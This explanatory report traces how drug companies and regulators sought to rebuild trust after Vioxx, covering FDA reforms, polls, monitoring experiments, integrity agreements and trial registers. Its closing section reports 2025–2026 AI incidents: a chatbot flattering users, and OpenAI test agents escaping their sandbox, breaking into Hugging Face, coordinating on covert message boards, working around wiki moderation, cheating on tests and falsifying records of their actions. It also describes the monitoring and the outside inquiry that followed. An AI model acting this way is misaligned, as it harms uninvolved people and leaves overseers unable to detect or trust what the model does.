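The Institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, came out in September 2006 and was more critical than he had predicted. It found that the FDA had too little money and authority to deal with drugs already on sale, and that relations between its approval and safety staff were poor. It recommended that the agency be able to order studies and label changes and fine companies that disobeyed. It also proposed a special symbol on the labels of new drugs, limits on advertising them to the public, and a review of the evidence on each within five years of approval. It recommended that the safety staff share authority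 over drugs already on sale, but not the fully independent safety office that Singh and Psaty had wanted.

Congress adopted much of this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, although it left out the advertising limits. The Act also required companies to publish trial results. Its main safety powers changed the position as follows:

| | When Merck sold Vioxx | After the 2007 Act |
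|---|---|---|
| Safety studies after approval | The FDA could usually only ask for them | The FDA can order them and fine companies that don't comply |
| Label changes | The FDA had to negotiate | The FDA can order a change if brief talks fail |
| Controls on use | Mostly by agreement with the company | The FDA can require a risk-management plan |
| Finding harms | Mainly reports from doctors, patients and companies | The FDA must also search health records |

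A risk-management plan can be as simple as a leaflet for patients or as strict as Celgene's controls on thalidomide.

The system for searching records is called Sentinel. Insurers and health organisations keep their own data but arrange it in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same query, for example to count heart attacks among people who started one drug or another, and they return totals without patients' names. Sentinel can therefore look for common illnesses that doctors would not think to blame on a drug. Krumholz said ordinary reporting would never have caught Vioxx because doctors would not have made that connection.

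### How well have the new powers worked?

The power to order studies addressed a weakness. In Knox (2007), the cardiologist Steven Nissen said that, by the FDA's own account, companies had carried out only 14% of post-approval studies as intended. Researchers writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017 followed 614 studies that the FDA had ordered or companies had promised in 2009 and 2010. After five or six years, companies had completed 54% and had not started 20%. The 14% and 54% figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest a large improvement that still left many safety questions unanswered. The fines are also small for a successful drug, since the maximum of $10 million is about a day and a half of Vioxx's sales in 2003.

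The FDA's power over labels has been useful. In 2015, for example, the agency required stronger warnings about heart attacks and strokes on all prescription painkillers in the same broad class as ibuprofen.

Evidence on the risk-management plans is less encouraging. The US health department's inspector general examined 49 of them in 2013 and reported that, according to the FDA, only seven met all their goals. Nearly half of the companies' assessments also lacked information the FDA had asked for, so it was often unclear whether a plan was failing or had not been measured.

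Sentinel grew quickly and now covers well over 100 million people. It had an early success with dabigatran, a new drug to prevent blood clots. Doctors had reported many cases of serious bleeding in patients taking it, but in 2012 the FDA used Sentinel's records to compare dabigatran with the older drug warfarin and found no higher rate of bleeding. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding from a new drug than from one they knew well.

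But Sentinel might not have settled whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. Kweder told the Senate that studies of heart attacks in ordinary patients are hard to interpret because smoking, aspirin use and other strong influences can distort the comparison. Insurers' records often lack this information. A system like Sentinel might have produced a warning much earlier than Graham's study, which took nearly three years, but Merck could have disputed the result and waited for a trial.

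### Did doctors and patients avoid similar drugs?

Prescriptions in England suggest that the scare spread to Celebrex, the closest substitute for Vioxx. Pharmacies there dispensed more than 2.5 million prescriptions for Celebrex in 2004, about 800,000 in 2005 and just under 340,000 in 2013, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Prescriptions for the wider group of anti-inflammatory painkillers fell much less, from 18.5 million in 1999 to 15.5 million in 2013. The drop in Celebrex prescriptions fits the withdrawal experiment described earlier, in which the effect spilled over to drugs of the same class.

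Even so, the fall in Celebrex prescriptions cannot be put down to lost trust alone, because European regulators added new warnings to all the COX-2 drugs in 2005, which gave doctors good medical reasons to prescribe them less. Some specialists still valued Vioxx. Alan Silman, a rheumatologist who had sat on VIGOR's safety committee, recalled a joke that every rheumatologist was stockpiling it. He and Krumholz both thought Merck should have kept it on sale, with the risks fully disclosed.

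### What the polls measured

Harris polls found that the share of Americans who thought drug companies were doing a good job fell from 79% in 1997 to 44% in 2004. Teichner cited these figures in *Big Drugs*, a story that opened with Vioxx. But the drug's withdrawal cannot have caused the fall, because Harris published the figures in June 2004, three months before Vioxx was withdrawn.

Earlier safety scares may have contributed, since companies had withdrawn several other drugs in those years. Teichner thought the main cause was prices. Over four years, wholesale prices had risen 26% for the cholesterol drug Lipitor and 35% for the blood thinner Plavix. That explanation is plausible, but asking people whether companies are doing a good job doesn't reveal their reasons.

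Surveys after the withdrawal asked more specific questions:

| Trust in | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Associated Press and Ipsos, around early 2005 | 85% were confident that prescription drugs are safe |
| The regulator | The same survey | 77% were confident that the FDA could ensure this |
| Companies' disclosure | Harris, January 2005 | 60% had little or no confidence that companies would promptly disclose side effects |
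| Companies in general | Harris, October 2006 | About 42% distrusted drug companies |

In the January 2005 poll of 2,404 adults described in FDAnews' *Public Confidence in Drug Companies Declining, Poll Shows*, only 5% were very confident that companies would disclose side effects promptly. But in the survey described in Ipsos' *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, a large majority thought the drugs themselves were safe. People who had taken Vioxx or a similar drug were nearly as confident in drug safety as everyone else (83%), though somewhat less confident in the FDA (71%).

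These answers are compatible if people rely on someone other than the manufacturer. Six in ten patients told Ipsos that they relied heavily on their doctor's advice. Among people who trusted the FDA, 94% thought drugs were safe, compared with 51% of those who did not. This gap fits Carpenter's argument about drug approval, but it could also just mean that some people are more trusting than others.

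In the October 2006 survey of 1,726 adults, however, 76% were fairly to extremely concerned about bad reactions to drugs taken as directed. The wording probably explains much of the difference from Ipsos' 85%, since a person can think drugs are generally safe and still worry about side effects. Respondents also gave the FDA and drug companies similar responsibility for safety (75% and 70%), so stronger regulation had not led them to excuse the companies.

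None of these surveys used the same question before and after September 2004. They show that many people distrusted drug companies after Vioxx, but not how much of that distrust Vioxx caused or how much of it later went away. They also covered the industry as a whole, so they don't show whether people trusted Merck less than its competitors.

### Prices, vaccines and the industry's reputation

Gallup has asked Americans for their overall view of different industries every year since 2001. In 2019 the drug industry came last of 25, with 27% viewing it positively. The Conversation lists several reasons for its poor reputation, including Vioxx, a rise of more than 400% in the price of the EpiPen, an emergency allergy treatment, and large settlements over illegal marketing and opioids. Vioxx had been withdrawn 15 years earlier, and its effect can't be separated from the rest.

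According to the same article, the pandemic and the new vaccines turned the industry's reputation around. The improvement did not last, and by August 2023 only 18% of Americans viewed the industry positively, the lowest figure Gallup had recorded up to then. Neither change reliably measures how honestly companies disclose side effects. A successful vaccine can improve a company's ratings without any change in how it handles safety data, and high prices can keep a company unpopular even if it publishes every bad result.

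## Do outside audits and published data make a drug company believable again?

After the Vioxx scandal, Merck's board paid outside lawyers to investigate the company, and Congress required drug companies to publish trial results. No survey shows whether either measure made people believe drug companies more. In experiments, outside checks can restore a company's reputation for honesty, but mainly when the company volunteers for them. Drug companies have broken the law while outsiders were checking them, so a check that reassures people may not prevent misconduct.

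### Volunteered and imposed monitoring

In *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, Nakayachi and Watabe (2005) tested binding commitments, which are promises backed by monitoring and a penalty the company cannot easily withdraw. Economists call this "hostage posting" because the company puts up something valuable it will lose if it cheats.

In the first experiment, 193 Japanese students read a real newspaper story about a well-known maker of musical instruments, which had recalled 1,073 electric pianos because of a risk of electric shock. They then read a supposed follow-up in which the company let a committee of academics and consumer representatives inspect its factory on demand, with the results made public, and promised to close the factory if the committee found any deception by managers. The committee inspected repeatedly, found no problems and disbanded. Half the students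 read that the company had offered all this itself, and the rest read that it had agreed after the government and consumer groups demanded it.

Students then rated the company's motives and ability from 1 to 5. The motives score, which combined honesty with concern for customers, was 3.81 if the company had volunteered and 2.77 if it had not. The ability scores were 3.54 and 2.94, respectively.

The second experiment, with 307 students, added a group who read about no monitoring at all. The company was a famous fast-food chain that had used chicken from Thailand, which had an outbreak of bird flu.

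| | Volunteered monitoring | Imposed monitoring | No monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived motives | 3.35 | 2.65 | 2.48 |
| Change in perceived motives since before the news | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.86 |
| Perceived ability | 3.18 | 2.99 | 2.89 |
| Willingness to eat there | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

Volunteering for monitoring restored the chain's reputation for good motives almost completely, while imposed monitoring made only a small difference that was not statistically significant. But students were just as willing to eat there when the monitoring was imposed, so if trust means willingness to depend on a company, imposed controls raised it as much as voluntary ones did.

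Nakayachi and Watabe suspected that tastes in food had hidden an advantage of volunteering, so they ran a third experiment with money. Each of 43 students received 500 yen (about $5) and could pass some or all of it to a partner. The partner would leave the room, have the money tripled, and then either come back to share everything equally or walk off with it. The partner, who secretly worked for the researchers, first left a wallet and phone in the room, either voluntarily or because the experimenter said to.

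Students passed about the same amount in both cases. The experimenter then pretended that taking the wallet and phone had been a mistake, and restarted the game without them. Students now passed more to the partner who had volunteered and less to the one who had not. So an imposed penalty seems to make people willing to rely on someone while it lasts, but a volunteered one can leave a good impression after it ends.

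These were small studies of students, and in both stories about companies the inspectors found nothing wrong. The results therefore apply to a company that made a serious promise and visibly kept it. The researchers warned companies not to use such offers as "a cheap trick".

### Why an offer can be informative

People learn something from a company's offer to be inspected only if a dishonest company would find the offer too costly to make. Suppose the offer would win back $10 million in sales, but a company that fails the inspection must close a factory worth $100 million. An honest company estimates a 2% chance that inspectors will wrongly fail it, so the offer has an expected cost of $2 million and is worth making. A dishonest company estimates a 60% chance of being caught, which makes its expected cost $60 million, so it doesn't make the offer. People can therefore reasonably infer from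 the offer that the company is honest.

The offer no longer separates honest companies from dishonest ones if the penalty is too small or the company can choose a friendly inspector, though it looks the same from outside. If the penalty is only $5 million, the dishonest company expects to lose $3 million and makes the offer too. It also makes the offer under the full penalty if its chosen inspector would catch it only 5% of the time, because its expected loss is then $5 million.

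A law that requires both companies to accept the original inspection doesn't show which one is honest either, but it gives the dishonest company a $60 million incentive to behave well. An imposed control can therefore improve a company's conduct without improving its reputation.

People also seem to read such offers as signs of remorse. Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, studied penance, such as paying a penalty, and regulation, meaning rules to prevent a repeat. Like apologies, both could repair trust, but only as far as they made the offender seem repentant. People also learned more from signs of repentance after a competence failure than after an integrity failure.

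*Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), a summary from the University of Southern California, describes four experiments in the United States and Singapore. Two used a game in which a virtual partner kept all the money the pair had earned together. The other two described a chief executive who asked staff to take a pay cut and then broke a promise to give up his own dividends. In some cases, a convincing apology restored more trust than preventive measures and promises of money. Peter Kim, one of the researchers, said that a penalty someone else imposes cannot show repentance. But a company can fake remorse, so it is a weaker reason for trust than a commitment that requires sacrifice.

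### How a corporate integrity agreement works

American drug companies have accepted outside monitoring many times, usually while settling a fraud case. Under a corporate integrity agreement, a health company accepts several years of compliance duties and outside review, and the inspector general of the US health department (HHS-OIG) agrees not to exclude it from Medicare, Medicaid and other government health programmes. Exclusion would devastate most drug makers, because those programmes would stop paying for their products.

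A corporate integrity agreement with a large company typically lasts five years. The company must appoint a compliance officer, write policies, train its staff, set up a confidential way to report wrongdoing and send the inspector general annual reports. It must also hire an outside reviewer, usually an accounting firm, law firm or consultant. According to HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*, the company chooses the reviewer, and most agreements give the inspector general 30 days to object. The company also pays for the review and cannot pass the cost on to the government.

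The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 652 agreements signed between July 2005 and July 2017. GAO's *Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements* (2018) reports that a company owed $2,500 for each day an annual report was late and $50,000 for each false certification. Over those twelve years the inspector general sent only 41 letters demanding penalties. The median demand was $18,000, and the total collected was about $5.4 million. More than half of the money came from one hospice company that had failed to fix its billing.

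The inspector general excluded only four organisations for breaking their agreements, and none was a drug maker. One was a national chain of clinics that mainly provided dental care to children on Medicaid. Between March 2012 and January 2014 it received five formal warnings for breaches, including not reporting serious problems with patient care. It lost its government business in September 2014.

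The small number of penalties could mean that most companies obeyed, as officials told GAO, or that nobody checked closely. Eight people monitored most of the agreements, with some help from other lawyers, and the office averaged 18 site visits a year. It visited the dental chain ten times but made no visits under about three-quarters of the agreements.

### Purdue Pharma

In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about OxyContin, a powerful opioid, by falsely marketing it as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. John L. Brownlee, the chief prosecutor in the case, testified that the $600 million settlement equalled 90% of the company's profit on OxyContin during the period of the offence (*Statement of John L. Brownlee*, 2007). Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and together paid $34.5 million, but none went to prison.

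But Purdue Frederick no longer sold OxyContin. Its affiliate Purdue Pharma did, and Purdue Pharma neither pleaded guilty nor faced exclusion. Brownlee said in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Big Pharma Commits the Crime, Doesn't Do the Time* (2007) that convicting Purdue Pharma would have ended Medicare coverage of the drug, and that "we didn't want that". His reason was that many patients in severe pain relied on it. But the government had then already shown that it did not want to use the largest penalty available to enforce any agreement with Purdue.

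Purdue Pharma signed a five-year integrity agreement with HHS-OIG. The *Corporate Integrity Agreement* notes that Purdue had already set up a voluntary compliance programme, with a compliance officer, a code of conduct and staff training. Much of the agreement required Purdue to maintain and extend that programme. The company also had to write policies to keep its payments to doctors lawful, including speaking fees, and design sales bonuses that did not encourage improper promotion.

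In November 2020 Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three felonies. It admitted conspiring to defraud the United States from May 2007, the month of the first guilty plea, to at least March 2017, according to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. The conspiracy continued throughout the integrity agreement. Purdue told the Drug Enforcement Administration, which polices addictive drugs, that it had an effective programme to stop its opioids reaching the illegal market, while it kept marketing them to more than 100 doctors and other providers whom it had good reason to suspect of supplying that market.

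The reviewers may have missed this partly because the agreement covered the rules of the FDA and government health programmes, while Purdue was deceiving a different agency. That does not explain the payments Purdue also admitted making to two doctors from June 2009, through its programme of paid talks, to get them to write more prescriptions. The agreement specifically required policies to prevent such payments, and it had about three more years to run when they began.

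In a 2020 statement about its new settlement, Purdue Pharma again described controls it had accepted. It said it had stopped promoting opioids to doctors, removed the family that owned it from its board and agreed to a "voluntary injunction" with an independent monitor. It had made these changes while facing many lawsuits, and it accepted the injunction only after filing for bankruptcy in 2019, so few people would have seen them as voluntary.

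On 28 April 2026 a judge sentenced Purdue to about $5.5 billion in criminal penalties. FOX 29's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026) reports that the government will collect only $225 million so that creditors, mainly state and local governments, can share what remains. Fox Business' *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case* (2026) reports that the judge told victims "your government failed you". Purdue closed three days after the sentencing, and a new company devoted to treating opioid addiction took over its assets.

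Like Purdue, Pfizer broke the law while under an agreement. It signed agreements in 2002 and 2004, and a third in 2009, when a subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally promoting Bextra, a painkiller of the same class as Vioxx. Some of that promotion took place while the earlier agreements were in force. Prosecutors complained that Pfizer had been breaking the law in one part of its business while negotiating a settlement over the same kind of offence in another.

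These cases prove that an agreement does not guarantee honest conduct, but agreements may still do some good. Nobody knows what the same companies would have done without one, and prosecutors are more likely to catch a second offence because they look harder at companies with a record.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The evidence on how an auditor's pay affects the results is much better, though it comes from factories rather than drug companies. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plants hired and paid. The rules had sensible safeguards on paper. For example, an auditing firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for false reports.

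Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, which made four changes:

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Payment | By the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central pool, at a fixed fee |
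| Checks on the auditor | Almost none | Engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. Most auditors reported figures just below the limit, which would have looked less suspicious than perfect results.

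Under the existing system, in which plants hired their own auditors, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant as meeting the standard. The new system, in which plants did not hire them, cut false passes by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly on the plants that had not hired them. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. The state adopted the reforms in 2015.

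The trial introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show whether random assignment mattered more than the surprise checks or the better pay. The regulator also had penalties that plants feared, and had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of them in the year before the trial. Accurate audits might have changed much less if nobody had acted on them.

The trial measured the plants' conduct and did not ask whether their neighbours trusted them. It still gives strong reason to doubt the usual arrangement, in which the company picks and pays its examiner, as happens under integrity agreements and happened with the Martin report on Vioxx. This doesn't mean those examiners were dishonest, but a clean result from them is weaker evidence than it looks.

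### GlaxoSmithKline's trial register

People who rely on an audit have to trust the auditor. A company can instead publish its data so that anyone with the skill can check it. The best-known early case began in June 2004, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil and Seroxat. He accused the company of hiding trials that suggested the drug did not work in children and might make some of them suicidal. GSK denied wrongdoing but settled within three months. It paid $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results on a public website.

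In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski used GSK's trial register to find trials of the company's diabetes drug Avandia, many of them unpublished. They combined 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with Avandia than with the comparison treatments. Sales of the drug collapsed. The FDA severely restricted it in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a review of a large trial did not confirm the increased risk.

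Openness worked here, even if the original warning was too strong, because outsiders raised a reasonable question about a drug that millions of people took. But it didn't make GSK more believable. A company that publishes its data gives critics more to examine, and in the short run it may look worse than a rival that publishes nothing.

GSK's public register also did not prove that the company was honest elsewhere. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to promoting Paxil illegally for children and to failing to give the FDA some safety data about Avandia between 2001 and 2007. The register was running for part of that period. GSK paid $3 billion in all and signed a five-year integrity agreement.

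GSK then went further than the law required. In January 2013 a group of campaigners, researchers and medical journals launched AllTrials, which called for every trial to be registered and every result published. GSK signed up the following month, the first large drug company to do so. It also began to let outside researchers apply for anonymised data on individual patients, and an independent panel judged the requests. Ben Goldacre, a doctor who had co-founded AllTrials and was one of the industry's harshest critics, welcomed the decision. This is about as close as the drug industry has come to the voluntary commitments in the experiments, although GSK made its commitment only months after pleading guilty.

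### What outsiders found in Study 329

Study 329, one of the paroxetine trials central to the New York case, compared paroxetine with an older antidepressant and a placebo in 275 adolescents with depression. A 2001 journal article described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective". Yet an internal company document from 1998 had advised that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to say that the drug had not been shown to work.

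In 2015 Joanna Le Noury, David Healy, Jon Jureidini and colleagues published a reanalysis in the *BMJ*, using the trial's original plan and GSK's records of individual patients. On the main scale of depression, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2001 article had emphasised other measures that were not in the plan. It had also listed five cases of suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine under the vague heading "emotional lability". The new team counted 11 among the 93 patients who took the drug.

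The researchers were not neutral, since some of them had worked as experts for people suing GSK. But they published their methods and data, so a sceptical reader can check their choices, which readers of the 2001 article could not do. Access was still difficult, because the patient records ran to about 77,000 pages and the team had to read them through a remote viewing system. It examined the records of only about a third of the patients.

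The correction also came too late to protect most patients. By 2015, regulators had been warning about antidepressants and suicidal behaviour in young people for more than ten years. GSK deserves some credit for opening the records, but it had less to lose by then because lawsuits had already exposed much of the story.

### Do companies obey the duty to publish?

The 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's powers also required the organisers of most drug trials to post results on a public website, normally within a year of finishing. In a 2020 *Lancet* paper, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under this law. Only 41% had posted their results on time, and 64% had posted them at all. The odds of complying were about three times as high for companies as for universities, hospitals and other non-government organisers.

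A legal duty to report trial results works much like a voluntary one when nobody enforces it. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any. The FDA sent its first formal warning in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. In 2022 the health department's inspector general looked at 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency, and found that the results of 37 were late or missing.

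Researchers seem to report results more honestly when they register their plans in advance, because they can't then quietly switch to a measure that looks better. In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a clear benefit on their main measure. From 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. The drop is striking, though other things changed over those years and the easiest discoveries may already have been made.

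Published results do not guarantee that doctors will believe the company behind them. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported an experiment in which 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as the trial's funder instead of the National Institutes of Health. Doctors took the quality of a trial into account, so good evidence helps a company, but they discounted even well-designed trials if a company had paid for them.

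### Why volunteered controls persuade but voluntary codes fail

In the experiments, controls restored a company's reputation only when the company volunteered them. But voluntary promises have a poor record in practice. In Britain and Sweden, industry bodies do much of the policing of drug advertising by enforcing a code. Anna Zetterqvist, Juan Merlo and Shai Mulinari examined the bodies' rulings from 2004 to 2012 and found more than one breach a week in each country. Companies paid charges of well under 0.1% of sales.

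The apparent conflict mostly disappears once we separate how a promise began from what happens to a company that breaks it:

| | Who started it | Who checked | Cost of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano maker in the experiment | The company | An outside committee | A closed factory |
| Industry advertising codes | Companies | An industry body | A small charge |
| Purdue's integrity agreement | The government | A reviewer the company chose | Exclusion in theory, small fines in practice |
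| Gujarat's reformed audits | The government | Randomly assigned auditors | Loss of water or power |

The piano maker made its offer voluntarily, but after that, outsiders could inspect the factory whenever they wanted and publish what they found. Companies can ignore most voluntary codes with little consequence, even after signing them. Under signalling theory, such codes should persuade nobody, because a dishonest company would sign them as readily as an honest one.

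The Gujarat trial suggests that compulsory controls can improve conduct when the checks are independent and the penalties are real. The experiments suggest that a company will get little moral credit for submitting to such controls, though customers may return anyway. A company that wants both better conduct and moral credit could volunteer for a strict control before anyone demands it, then make it hard to cancel, for instance by writing it into a contract or asking for a law that requires it.

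It is less clear whether the public can tell a strict commitment from a weak one. Nakayachi and Watabe did not test a voluntary promise with a friendly inspector or a trivial penalty. If people respond mainly to a company's decision to volunteer, a weak offer could raise trust nearly as much as a strict one, and a dishonest company would have good reason to make it.

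## How did AI developers respond to the failures of 2025 and 2026, and did trust fall?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute attacked the computer systems of people and companies uninvolved in the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with explanations, pauses in some of their work and limited outside review. Surveys since then show that most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. They don't show that these failures caused the distrust, because trust was already low and pollsters rarely asked the same question about the companies before and after July.

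### A chatbot that flattered its users

An earlier failure at OpenAI was much simpler. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations within about a week of the release. In the second, it admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but said it had released the update anyway because its other tests and trial users' ratings looked good. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking future releases.

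Most people would probably call this a competence failure, though it resembles the hospital case in which a tester asks for another week and a manager refuses. Users could see the fault in their own conversations, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden it, and restoring the old version fixed it. The failures of 2026 mostly happened where users couldn't see them and were much harder to fix.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

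On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that developers share, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had detected the intrusion itself and told law enforcement, but did not know which model was responsible.

OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and announced this the next day. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill with many of the usual safeguards switched off. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way to get online, looked for ways to cheat on the test and broke into Hugging Face.

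In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack. But the headline presented the two companies as partners addressing a security incident, and the text mentioned no missed warnings. A week later, OpenAI added that its models had also got into four accounts on other services during the attack, and into a few more during other tests. Greg Brockman, the company's president, dodged journalists' questions about the incident at an event on 23 July, according to Fortune (2026). In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to ask for more details, CyberScoop reported.

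OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm that staff traced to the message board, but they decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

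OpenAI said the people who dealt with the crash had not known about the message board or understood its importance. By that account, this was a failure of competence, because the warnings never reached anyone who both understood them and could act. The company also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", which is close to an apology.

In its defence, OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that ChatGPT's normal settings could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the test. These estimates suggest that remedies exist, but also that OpenAI already had much of what it needed to prevent the attack and had not used it on its own tests. The monitoring estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

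Critics disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved for disclosing the incident. The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gave it some credit for coming forward quickly once it knew, but pointed out that Hugging Face had already gone to the authorities. OpenAI could have expected investigators to trace the attack eventually, so its disclosure is weaker evidence of honesty than one that nobody else could have forced.

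### The training pause

OpenAI explained itself and also changed how it trains and monitors its models. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also widened its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitoring system raises a serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

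A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than a promise. But OpenAI chose how long it lasted, checked its own compliance and faced no penalty for ending it early, so the pause was not binding like the commitments in the piano and chicken experiments. OpenAI also openly said that it paused because early evidence suggested Astra, its next model, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks, so we can't tell how long it would have paused for the Hugging Face attack alone.

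Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same article lists four people who worked on safety or ethics at OpenAI and recently left, including the head of safety systems. People leave jobs for many reasons, so their departures are only weak evidence that staff had lost confidence in the company.

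OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and disclosed that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused the company of putting performance and profit first, knowing that this could endanger the public. He was in effect alleging an integrity failure. Disclosing the weakness answers a charge of hiding it, but not one of accepting it for commercial reasons.

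### What METR found

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the attack. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some joined even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

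OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to get the test's answers, but METR concluded from the investigation that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

The investigators published the inquiry's terms, which were restrictive. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems by agents, or the company's investigation and planned reforms. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents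 to analyse them, and the agents were often unreliable.

Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, said these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*). David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for access. The investigators partly conceded Krueger's point. They wrote that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

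Senator Blumenthal objected that OpenAI had allowed data from only one week. He was roughly right about what the investigators read, but OpenAI also invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

The inquiry is most useful as an account of what the agents did. It could not establish why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue, because their conduct was out of scope. Without knowing their reasons, we can't tell whether the failure was one of competence or integrity. Merck's board had at least asked Martin to examine the managers' conduct over Vioxx, although many people doubted his findings. A later section considers whether evaluators with standing access would do better.

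### The incident OpenAI did not announce

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over part of a largely dormant German programming website that anyone could edit. The agents used it for about two months as another message board, where they shared tips on cheating in their tests. Nolan reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a way around the deletions.

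OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. The researchers had noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after the site received visits they linked to OpenAI, and they inferred that OpenAI employees had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than denying that executives had.

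According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's defence was that the wiki incident resembled misbehaviour it had already described in its research, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. This defence has some merit. Anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents did not have to break in, and the harm was small. OpenAI had also announced other failures itself. On 20 July, it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended internal use of a model after seeing new kinds of failure. In August, it disclosed that a model had broken into a real website during a test conducted by the security firm Irregular, because the test's fictional target had the same address.

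The defence is less convincing because two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. Blumenthal also cited a Time magazine report in which an OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

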